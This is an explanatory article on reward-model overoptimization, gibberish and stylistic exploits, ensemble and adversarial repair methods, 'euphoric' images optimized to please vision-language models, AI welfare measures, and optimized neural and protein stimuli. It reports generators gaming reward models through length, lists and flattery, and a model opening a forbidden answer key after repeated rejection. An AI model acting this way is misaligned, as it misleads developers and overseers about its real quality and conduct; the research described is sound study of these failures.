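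*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula for the divergence is only an upper limit. For instance, if a generator always gives the same response, picking the best of n leaves its output unchanged, so the divergence is zero.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is much more sensitive to the constants. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 7.4 to 20.

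Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different errors. If the small model's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for noise, but the gold reward would never fall. They think the fall, and so most of β, comes from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length and still does when answers are far too long. As the reward models got larger, β shrank smoothly.

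One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one the small model scored highest was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored higher than the sponge on the small model (0.90 against 0.23) but lower on the gold model (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

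### Later results on overoptimization

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which the true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average true reward can rise by no more than roughly

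s·√(2·min(K, log M))

The log M appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the average. The KL divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with log M, so a thousand times more data adds about 7. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on √(log M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models.

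The rise and fall also appears with other methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines at high KL divergence for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models against language models that judged which of two stories was better. A larger judge gave the results Elo ratings, as in chess. When training against one of the judges, the rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered at once, but training against the quick judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not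 explain the result, but accuracy on the fixed test was a poor guide to which judge to train against.

### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

The generators in these experiments wrote ordinary language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead used an optimizer that did not have to produce language and had access only to the reward model's score. They targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They ran the search in two settings and compared eight outputs for each of 100 prompts with an answer from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. As a control, they scored random sequences of *tokens*, the word pieces that language models read and write.

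| Responses | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Search, first setting | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Search, second setting | 43.78 | 100% |

The search produced repeated scraps of code, punctuation and text in several languages. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one of these outputs scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The average gap in the first setting was 16 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large means a person would prefer GPT-5's answer about once in ten million comparisons.

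The reward model does not give high scores to everything unfamiliar, since none of the random token sequences beat GPT-5. In the second setting, the outputs averaged −18.15 before the search began, and only 1.1% of them beat GPT-5. Most nonsense scores badly, so the search must have found specific flaws by following the score. Uniformly random tokens are only one kind of nonsense, though, and repetitive random text would have been closer to what the search found.

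The flaws do not seem to lie in single fragments. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the outputs from the first setting, the average score stayed below GPT-5's at lengths up to 1,792 tokens, where it was about 7. It then jumped above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. Truncating also removes the ending, so this doesn't show whether the length or the ending matters.

A high benchmark rank did not protect against this problem, which also appeared in a sister model built on a different language model, Qwen3. On that sister model, GPT-5's answers averaged 8.12 and random tokens −7.94, while the two searches reached 16.86 and 14.81. A developer who tested either model on good answers, bad answers and random tokens would have found nothing wrong.

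### Exploits that read like good answers

Anyone can see that these outputs are nonsense. Other exploits are harder to recognize because they consist of things that good answers also contain. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against reward models and found several:

- A chat assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of answers were lists, whether people had preferred them or not.
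- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nowhere near that long.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and dropped numbers, which leaves fewer claims to get wrong.

No single summary in the second group is obviously an exploit. Some extra length probably helps, though the gain fades gradually as the summary grows. The change is much easier to see in statistics over many responses, such as average length, than in any one response.

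Flattery is also hard to classify as an exploit, because people may really prefer it. A flattering answer that wins comparisons is an exploit if the score is meant to measure correctness or usefulness, but not if it is meant to measure which answer people prefer. More human ratings of the same kind cannot settle the question, since the raters would favour the flattery again.

### Disagreement between reward models

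Disagreement between reward models can point to exploits in text, as it does for images in GARDO. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 text reward models for each of three tasks, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But in two of the tasks, two models with different *pretraining* (the initial training on general text) disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Reinforcement learning against one model increased the disagreement.

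*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that uses disagreement between reward models to find responses that one of them scores too highly. It trains a language model to write responses that one reward model scores above average and another scores very low, then keeps those where the two scores differ far more than usual. Four people compared these with other responses and confirmed that three leading reward models had ranked a worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Ordinary overoptimization did so in only 18% to 24% of cases, because it often produced good responses with small quirks such as too much formatting.

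The exploits differed between models. One model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Few exploits worked on more than one model, so a second model could expose them.

Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between reward models had a correlation of −0.05 with a gold reward on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from Adv-RM. A large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but penalizing small ones during training mostly adds noise. The −0.70 correlation partly results from how Adv-RM chooses responses, because it looks for ones that the second model scores low, and that model had learned from the same gold reward.

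A shared flaw causes no disagreement at all. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal one. Suppose each model's score is the true quality, plus an error c common to all models, plus an error u of its own. If the quality were lower by some amount and the common error higher by the same amount, every score would be exactly the same. With J models and independent errors, the variances are

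error of the average score: Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement: Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

Averaging more models shrinks only the error specific to each model (u), and the disagreement between models doesn't depend on the error they share (c). In one test, four real reward models had such similar errors that averaging them helped only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones.

Averaging several reward models has produced modest gains in experiments. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when they shared the same pretraining and to 90% when their pretraining differed. Afrin and Shihab used reward models to pick among a weak generator's answers to school mathematics problems. Averaging five models raised the share of correct picks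 from about 7% to 10%, and no more sophisticated way of combining them was reliably better.

Averaging did not stop the readable exploits either. Eisenstein and colleagues still saw the lists and long summaries when they used the combined score, because every model in the group rewarded them. They suggest that the models all extrapolate in the same way when responses are far from the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where the combined reward of several evaluators kept rising late in training while the share of correct answers fell.

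### Retraining on the exploits

Bukharin and colleagues also used the exploits to repair the reward model, much as adversarial training does for image classifiers. They paired about 1,000 exploits with ordinary responses, labelled the ordinary responses as preferred, and trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original data. They then searched for exploits of the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer found exploits.

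Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before, but their best performance was only slightly better. Repair mainly delays the decline, which helps a developer who cannot tell exactly when to stop. The whole procedure took three times as much compute as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 exploits made the results worse, probably because the exploits were similar to one another.

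The search no longer works after two rounds, but a different search might. Classifiers retrained on fooling images were still fooled by new ones, and a stronger attack broke an image defence that had seemed sound. Adv-RM also misses any response that both of its reward models overrate, so it would probably not correct a shared bias toward lists. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reports greater robustness from a similar method that adds discovered failures equal to 5% of the training examples. The paper notes that the method does not explain the failures it finds and cannot find them all. Zhang and colleagues propose retraining on their gibberish examples but have not tested this.

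### How language habits limit the search

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the generator writes. A generator that starts as a language model almost never writes gibberish, so the high reward for gibberish rarely affects its training. The starting model acts as a prior, and a KL penalty strengthens that prior by penalizing departures from it.

An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how high the charge can be. They searched for a token sequence that a reward model called Starling 7B would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the language model Llama 2 would write it with a probability of about e^−1340. If a generator used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise wrote like Llama 2, the KL divergence would be

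0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1340) ≈ 13.35

and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The same divergence would be enough to choose the best of 1.7 million ordinary responses.

The penalty has this effect only if it refers to the starting generator. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares it with a bonus for varied output, which ignores where the generator started. Training stayed stable with a well-tuned KL penalty. With the bonus, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL divergences that a smaller and a larger model tolerated, so no single limit on the divergence is safe for every model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted only as early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

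Training can also override a language model's habit of writing normal text. Adv-RM's generator began as an ordinary language model but learned to insert random text and leave out punctuation because its training rewarded doing so.

Habits offer the least protection against exploits that ordinary text already contains. If a generator writes lists 8% of the time, raising that to 50% requires a KL divergence of only

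0.5 × log(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.92) ≈ 0.61

This is less than a twentieth of the amount needed to use the gibberish 1% of the time. A limit tight enough to rule out the lists would also rule out choosing the best of four responses.

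## Images optimized to please a language model

The reward models described so far score another network's output. A language model can also supply a score if someone asks it which of two things it prefers. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues used such answers to make images that a *vision-language model*, which accepts pictures as well as text, prefers to almost anything else. They call these images *euphorics*. The images look like coloured noise to people, but the models describe them as showing kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a baby.

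Ren and colleagues studied *functional wellbeing*, which the Center for AI Safety defines as behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. They do not claim that current models are conscious, but they argue that the images support the idea of functional wellbeing, because optimizing an image only to win comparisons also changed several other measures.

### From choices to a score

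The search needed a number to raise. Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of experiences, such as two conversations laid out as if the model had taken part in them. They asked which had made it "more happy / less sad" and accepted only A or B as an answer. As Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains, they then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which gives each option an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ. In its usual form,

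P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If both standard deviations are 1, an option whose utility is 2 higher wins 92% of the time. The formula works much like the Bradley–Terry model, but σ lets some options receive less consistent answers than others.

The search for a euphoric starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the model's preference with respect to the 196,608 colour values of a 256-by-256-pixel image. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, describes a run on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open model from Alibaba. The image's utility began near −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 of the 500 steps, and levelled off near 4.5. When the model ranked 30 images together with 644 written descriptions, it placed the euphorics above 97% to 100% of the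 descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends".

### What else changed

The search used only choices, but other measures moved too:

| Measure | Comparison | With euphorics |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported happiness, from 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Sentiment of free text | – | 0.48 higher |
| Conversations without a confidently negative score | 79.3% | 96.3% |
| Euphoric option chosen in repeated play, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 25% (chance) | 82% |

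The last row comes from a test in which the model chose among four unlabelled options in each of 100 rounds. Each option led to a different kind of image: euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural, or optimized to be disliked. The model had to try every option once and could then choose freely. Two other Qwen models picked the euphoric option 61% and 78% of the time.

Models could also end a conversation by calling a function. Ren told Gioino (2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*) that a euphoric image made them less likely to do so. Scores on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, instruction-following and programming did not fall meaningfully, so the images had not simply confused the models. When researchers offered euphorics as a reward, models complied with unsafe requests more often, usually by less than 5 percentage points.

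Some of these measures are more independent of the search than others. The share of conversations without a confidently negative score comes from the same kind of utility that the search raised. The self-report question, about how happy an experience made the model feel, is close to the original question of which of two experiences made it happier. The sentiment of free text and the use of the stop function are further from that original question, so changes in them are more informative.

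### Texts that people can read

Ren and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to find texts that a model rates as highly as possible in a hypothetical comparison. The Center for AI Safety published the text for Qwen 2.5 72B, which begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze, sound of children's laughter nearby" and goes on to mention fresh bread, soft grass under bare feet and a loved one's hand.

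The text is readable partly because it had to describe something that could plausibly happen, a constraint reported in theposthumanist's blog post *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, which criticizes the paper for not drawing moral conclusions. Without this constraint, the search produced text that did not look human. The constraint is a regularizer, and presumably excludes both gibberish and simple promises of unlimited happiness.

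The readable texts are better evidence than the images in one way, because anyone can read them instead of relying on the model's description of the input. But the search was limited to plausible events, so the everyday setting is weak evidence that the model likes everyday scenes. The text also ends with a string of words such as "safe", "loved", "happy" and "content", and a model could prefer it just because those words are associated with happiness. Removing them while keeping the scene would test this.

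Text that people can read may still be an exploit. In contrived settings, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety describes preferences like this as alien to human values, but they could also mean that the comparison no longer measures what the model values after this much optimization. To tell which, one could check whether the model also favours pleasant afternoons over lives when neither option has been optimized.

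### The argument from agreement

Ren and colleagues argue that the shift in self-reports and sentiment is evidence of a shared underlying construct. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because exploits often raise only the targeted score, and Ba and colleagues' training on CLIP lowered two other scores. A flaw confined to A-or-B questions would not explain why free text also became more cheerful.

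Self-reports and pairwise choices also agree moderately without optimized images. Across 42 models, their average correlation was 0.47, which means that one measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. The correlation was higher in more capable models.

A simpler explanation for the euphorics, however, is that the model misperceives them. If an adversarial image makes a model "see" kittens, the model will choose the image, report a higher rating, write more cheerfully and carry on the conversation, just as it might after a real photograph of kittens. All of these measures come later in the same network and depend on the same mistaken perception. *Phi* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation more plausible by showing that optimized images can shift the preferences a multimodal model expresses in its responses.

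The two explanations are partly compatible, because people also feel better when they see something pleasant. They disagree about what happens between the perception and the measures. Let k be how pleasant the perceived content is, and let mᵢ be one of the measures. If there is a common state w that resembles wellbeing, then

w = b·k and mᵢ = aᵢ·w + noise

Without a common state, each measure responds to the content separately:

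mᵢ = cᵢ·k + noise

Substituting the first equation into the second gives mᵢ = aᵢ·b·k + noise, which has the same form as the last equation. An image that raises k therefore raises every measure in both cases, however many there are. To test whether w exists, researchers would have to change it while keeping the perceived content the same.

Whether a euphoric counts as an exploit depends on the concept the score is meant to track. If the score should track pleasant things in a picture, the image is an exploit, because it contains no kittens or other pleasant things. If it should track what this model chooses, the image is a success. If it should track wellbeing, the answer depends on w.

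### Transfer and matched photographs

Euphoric images had little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for. Any capable vision-language model would recognize a real photograph of kittens, so the noise does not depict kittens in a way that other models can recognize. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* suggests that the noise exploits patterns of judgement specific to one model.

This counts against the images containing some universally pleasant pattern that people cannot see. It does not settle whether the images work through perception or wellbeing, since a model could mistake noise for kittens, or reach a state like w, in a way peculiar to that model. Testing the images on separately trained copies of the same model, as Crawford and colleagues did with classifiers, would show whether their effect depends on chance features of one training run or on something the design and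 data reliably produce.

A more direct test would compare the noise with photographs or collages that the model describes in the same words, measuring the effects of each on self-reports, free text and stopping. If the effects were equal, perceived content would be enough to explain them. If the noise had a much larger effect, something that the description leaves out would have to be contributing.

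Euphorics, which are images optimized to please a language model, scored higher than the best natural image and won against pleasant natural images in repeated play. But the two kinds of image may have looked different to the model. One description of a euphoric lists kittens, baby pandas, peacocks, hearts and smiley faces, which is more than most photographs contain. Williams says euphorics are more like *superstimuli*, or exaggerated versions of ordinary triggers, than drugs. On that view, even a large advantage over a photograph of a single kitten would be unsurprising.

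The long list also suggests that the image may push the model towards a positive tone, so that it describes whatever it is shown in pleasant terms. The kittens would then be another effect of the image rather than the cause of the other effects. Factual questions with neutral answers, such as how many animals there are and where, could help test this, because a model that really represents kittens should answer them consistently.

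*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep) studies the preferences of vision-language models using less drastic changes to images. It starts from ordinary images, such as product photos, and infers preferences from the model's choices between edited versions. People can usually see what an edit changed, so it is much easier to tell what a choice was based on.

### Evidence from inside the models

Ren and colleagues trained *linear probes* on twelve open models to predict an experience's utility from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The probes predicted 82.9% of choices correctly, compared with 84.6% for the utilities fitted to the choices themselves. The activations therefore contain information about preference before anyone asks the model a question.

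But a probe can measure a quantity that the model never uses. It might also be measuring how pleasant the content is, which is k, not w. Williams points out that Ren and colleagues did not change activations along the direction their probes found. If changing them made a model end a conversation while the content stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that one internal state drives the measures.

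Williams describes another such intervention by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who trained a small language model to navigate a maze and identified a direction in its activations that separated good outcomes from bad. Pushing the activations towards the good end made the model's answers more positive and more confident, and made it refuse fewer requests. The same happened in models that had never been trained on the maze. The experiment used no images, so misperception cannot explain why these measures moved together.

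That result supports a common internal variable, though it may not be wellbeing. Han and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. Williams notes that a calm chess player can track a winning position without feeling much pleasure. Separately, Gilg and colleagues found a direction that controlled which tasks a model chose. Removing it left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, and steering along it had no effect in a larger model. The direction was therefore at most part of the mechanism.

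Williams also proposes a test without images. A model would choose between unlabeled buttons, some of which directly alter its activations along a supposed pleasure direction and some of which do nothing. If it kept returning to the button that raised the activations, and wrote no text in between from which it could infer its own state, its choices would depend on the internal change itself. The repeated-play test with euphorics cannot show this, because a model that likes pictures of kittens would also keep choosing them.

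### Agreement in ordinary conversations

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) formally require that different measures of a supposed state agree, and that the state predict behaviour in settings unlike the one that produced it. They tested Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, by repeatedly rejecting its answers. Every measure moved towards distress, but the measures did not change together. For instance, a judge rated the model's replies to impossible puzzles as highly frustrated, while an internal frustration probe did not move significantly. Self-reported distress stayed high after the frustration had disappeared from the replies. Jhaveri and colleagues think this reflects a family of related states rather than a single one.

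The model also broke rules in 65% of trials after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. The internal probes predicted this rule-breaking, but pushing activations along the probes' directions did not reproduce it. The set-up also did not carry over to an arithmetic task. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore consider both requirements only partly met.

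Xiao and colleagues object that measures of AI welfare have no outside check, because the same training produces both the model and the signs of its welfare. Jhaveri and colleagues answer that functional welfare only has to explain behaviour, so a failed prediction can count against it. They also define it in terms of the model's sense of progress towards its goals, which makes it unclear whether euphorics affect it at all, since seeing kittens brings a model no closer to finishing a task. The Center for AI Safety's definition has no such condition, so the claim that euphorics affect functional welfare is easier to support but less informative.

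Behaviour such as use of the stop function also needs careful interpretation. Models tended to stop conversations that they rated as making them less happy, but the strength of this link varied widely between models. Williams suggests that training may teach a model which topics are inappropriate, and that this judgement could lead it both to stop a conversation and to report sadness. The scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro fit that suggestion. Attempts to make the model break its rules scored −1.63, lower than conversations with users in crisis, at −1.34.

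### Whose preferences the answers describe

Even a common internal state might belong to a character the model is playing. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it is still unclear whether the reports express a system's actual feelings or represent what a helpful assistant would feel. Sebo warns against treating the assistant's apparent interests as strong evidence of consciousness. Taking them at face value could also lead people to overlook what might be good or bad for the system behind the character. He advises taking functional wellbeing seriously, but not yet literally.

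Some evidence from inside the model supports this caution. Researchers at Anthropic found directions in Claude's activations that correspond to emotions, and the model used the same directions for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. Williams takes this as a reason to consider that the directions represent beliefs about someone's emotions. The readable euphoric raises a similar doubt because it describes feeling grass under bare feet, which a language model doesn't have. Its high score is easier to explain if the model answered as a person would, or as a character modelled on one.

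## Optimized stimuli and proteins tested by experiment

Some scores predict something a laboratory can measure, such as how strongly a brain cell will fire when an animal sees an image, or what shape a protein will fold into. Researchers can then optimize an input on the network and test it on a real brain or protein.

### Why an extreme prediction may be right or wrong

Optimized images usually have higher predicted responses than any photograph. Suppose a neuron responds to a certain curve. The curve's strength, a, runs from 0 to 1 in photographs, and the neuron fires 20a times per second. A network trained on photographs learns this rule exactly. A search then produces an image with a = 4, for which the network predicts 80 spikes per second. That is correct if the neuron keeps following the rule, but too high if the neuron levels off at 25 spikes per second. We can't tell which from photographs,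 because none has a above 1.

The network might instead have learned 20a + 20b, where b is the strength of a faint texture that the neuron doesn't respond to and that photographs almost never contain. The search could then reach a prediction of 80 with a = 1 and b = 3, but the neuron would fire only 20 times per second.

A measured response of 80 would show that the image is a true extreme, while a response of 20 would show that most of its score came from exploiting the model. A response of 25 would be higher than the response to any photograph but far below the prediction. An experiment therefore needs to compare the measured response with both the prediction and the response to the best photographs.

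### Mouse neurons

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded over 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five awake mice while showing them 5,100 greyscale photographs. Overnight, they trained networks to predict each neuron's response, then used gradient ascent to find the image predicted to excite each of 150 neurons per mouse most. They suppressed fine noise by blurring the image and averaging the gradient over four networks. On later days, they showed these images to the same mice.

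For each neuron, Walker and colleagues compared predicted and measured responses to all 150 images, and the correlation averaged 0.68. But only one of those images was made for that neuron, so the correlation mostly measures how well the network predicts which images produce little response. Comparing the neuron's optimized image with control images is a better test of whether the network found the neuron's peak response. The optimized images and most of the controls had the same brightness and contrast, so that these properties alone could not make one image produce a stronger response than another.

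| Control image | Neurons | Optimized image stronger | Significantly stronger | Control significantly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image for a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best patch of stripes | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 photographs, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

Most of these optimized images were therefore at least partly true extremes. However, the photographs were also chosen using the network, which may have missed some that would have driven the neurons more strongly. Walker and colleagues selected neurons that responded reliably and whose responses the network predicted well, with the largest improvements over the linear model. Exploits are probably more common for neurons whose responses the network predicts badly.

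Many of the optimized images contained sharp corners and checkerboards. The neurons responded more strongly to these images than to the smooth stripes that textbooks describe as ideal for this part of the brain. An odd-looking image is therefore not necessarily an exploit, even though a checkerboard would look like a gradient artifact in a visualization of an image classifier.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) tested how much the exact pattern matters by altering a neuron's best image in two ways. One set of images varied in ways that should preserve the neuron's response, while the other contained smaller changes in random directions. The randomly changed images produced only 55% of the response to the first set, so general resemblance to the best image was not enough to preserve the response.

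### Monkey neurons and the limits of prediction

In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo optimized images on a network model of V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway, and used them to drive neurons in macaques. The 2023 review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* says the measured responses in the mouse and V4 experiments matched the predicted firing rates.

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, found a much weaker match when they reanalysed the V4 recordings. They fitted models to the neurons' responses to naturalistic images (computer-drawn objects on photographic backgrounds), then tested the models on new naturalistic images and on the optimized ones. The table shows how many neurons' responses a model based on ResNet50 predicted well or badly, measured by the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

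| Test images | Correlation above 0.6 | Correlation below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | 85% of neurons | None |
| Optimized | 38% | 40% |

Ren and Bashivan's figures show that a model can predict responses to naturalistic images well and still fail on optimized ones. The original experiment used a single network to make the images, so nearly all of the 38 networks they examined had no role in making them. The figures therefore don't measure how well the original network predicted responses to its own images.

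Unpredictable neural responses to abstract images do not fully explain this. When Ren and Bashivan fitted the model to optimized images instead, it predicted responses to other optimized images better but was almost useless for naturalistic ones. The network contained suitable features for both, but neither kind of image alone was enough to determine how to combine them. The same problem arises in the example above, where we cannot tell from photographs whether the texture b matters.

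Networks with adversarial training often predicted the responses to optimized images better. Among those networks, though, greater robustness did not reliably mean better predictions.

### Evolving images on the neurons themselves

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did without a model of the neuron. Their score was the firing rate of real neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region that responds to objects and faces. A neuron supplies no gradient, so they used simulated evolution:

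1. The image generator that Nguyen and colleagues had used for feature visualization turns 40 codes (lists of numbers) into pictures.
2. The monkey sees each picture for a tenth of a second while an electrode records the response.
3. The ten best codes survive, and the program makes 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the codes that did well.
4. The cycle repeats for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

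Responses to the evolved images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. Many of the evolved images showed no identifiable object.

These results can't come from a network's errors, because no network predicted the responses. They could partly reflect chance bursts of firing, since the search favours images that coincided with one. But Ponce and colleagues retested one neuron with its evolved images two days later, and images from later generations still produced stronger responses than early ones.

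Real neurons can therefore respond beyond the range of the natural images tested, which numbered 2,550 in the larger sets. Ponce and colleagues suggest that neurons are tuned to ways things differ, such as eye size, and that these scales extend past anything an animal normally sees. Earlier experiments had found that neurons often respond more to a distorted version of a picture than to the original.

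Whether such an image is an exploit still depends on which concept the neuron's firing is taken to indicate. Images optimized for one neuron repeatedly evolved into a black dot on a tan background, and Ponce and colleagues think this neuron may resemble known cells that respond best to the sight of a single eye. The dot accurately shows what excites the neuron, but it would be an exploit if a researcher took the neuron's firing as a sign of a face.

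The evolved images also helped predict responses to ordinary photographs. Ponce and colleagues looked for photographs that a late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, represented as similar to a neuron's evolved image. In three monkeys, these photographs excited the neuron more than dissimilar ones did.

In a search on real neurons, the monkey can see at most about 10,000 pictures in a session, far fewer than a network can process overnight. The search is also limited to what the generator can draw. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) addresses this second limit by running two searches on the same neuron at once, each with a different generator. A feature that appears in both is less likely to be an artifact of either generator.

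### Human brain scans

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied the method to people. They used *fMRI*, which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called *voxels*, each containing many neurons. Their model predicted each voxel's response from the activations of the classifier Inception V3. They fitted it to scans of people who had watched two hours of film clips.

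They then optimized images for five visual regions and showed them to people in a scanner. The score subtracted what the regions had in common, so the search favored images that set one region apart. In each of two people, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them. In one person, the difference was significant for the regions that respond to bodies, faces and scenes, but in the other it was significant only for the face region. Images based on the average of four people also worked on four other people, with significant differences in three regions.

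Shinkle and Lescroart compared the optimized images only with one another. An ordinary photograph of a face would presumably also excite the face region more than an image designed for the scene region. Their experiment confirms that the images contain the right kind of content, but it does not show that they excite their target regions more than photographs do, or as strongly as predicted.

### A stronger face that only a model has seen

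*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) has the opposite gap. They compared an optimized image with a photograph but did not show either to anyone in a scanner. TRIBE v2 is a model from Meta that predicts fMRI responses to video. Bladon and Bent optimized a still image to raise the model's prediction for the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, relative to the rest of the cortex. The resulting image had recognizable eyes, a nose and a mouth.

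| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The predicted response in the face area is about four times as large for the optimized face as for the photograph. Bladon and Bent interpret the optimized face as an adversarial "super-stimulus" and have not yet shown it to people, which they leave to future work.

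The comparison used only one photograph, whereas Walker and colleagues chose the best of 5,000. Bladon and Bent also turned the photograph grey and repeated it to make a motionless video, unlike the films TRIBE v2 was trained on. A good picture of a face might therefore score higher than this photograph's 0.080.

When Bladon and Bent allowed the search to use colour, the predicted response rose only to 0.343, but the image gained a pink and teal tint and a fine texture over the face. They regard the texture as an exploit and the grey image's score as more trustworthy. That is reasonable, but removing colour prevents only one kind of exploit, and the grey image may contain others that are less visible. They also ran the search several times, and the highest-scoring image was not clearly the most face-like.

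Showing people both versions in a scanner, along with many photographs of faces, would settle much of this. If the grey image excited the face area more than the best photographs did, it would be a true extreme for that area. If the colour image did no better than the grey one, that would support the view that the colour image's texture affects only the model.

### Running a protein predictor in reverse

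A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 common kinds, and the sequence of amino acids largely determines how the chain folds. AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts the folded shape from the sequence and gives a confidence score that estimates how reliable the prediction is. Protein designers can search for a sequence that gets a high confidence score, a method they call *hallucination*.

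Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used this method to design proteins that assemble into symmetrical groups of identical chains. They started from a random sequence and gave AlphaFold2 several copies of it. They then changed the sequence step by step to improve a score that combined AlphaFold2's confidence with a measure of how evenly the chains were arranged. A few hundred steps were usually enough to produce a confident prediction.

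Researchers chose 150 high-scoring designs and had bacteria make them. Almost none dissolved, which usually means the chains have clumped together instead of folding properly. The median yield was 9 milligrams per litre. Of the few designs that dissolved slightly, none had both the right size and the right internal structure.

Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had produced adversarial sequences, with high confidence scores but unrealistic physical properties. AlphaFold2 was trained on proteins whose structures researchers could determine, so its training data probably included few chains that clump. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) also reports failures of AlphaFold2's confidence scores.

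Hallucination had worked better in an earlier study that used an older predictor, trRosetta. Researchers ran trRosetta in reverse, and 62 of the 129 designs they tested were soluble, according to *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes* (2023). Those designs were single chains, which are easier to make than assemblies.

### Keeping the shape and replacing the sequence

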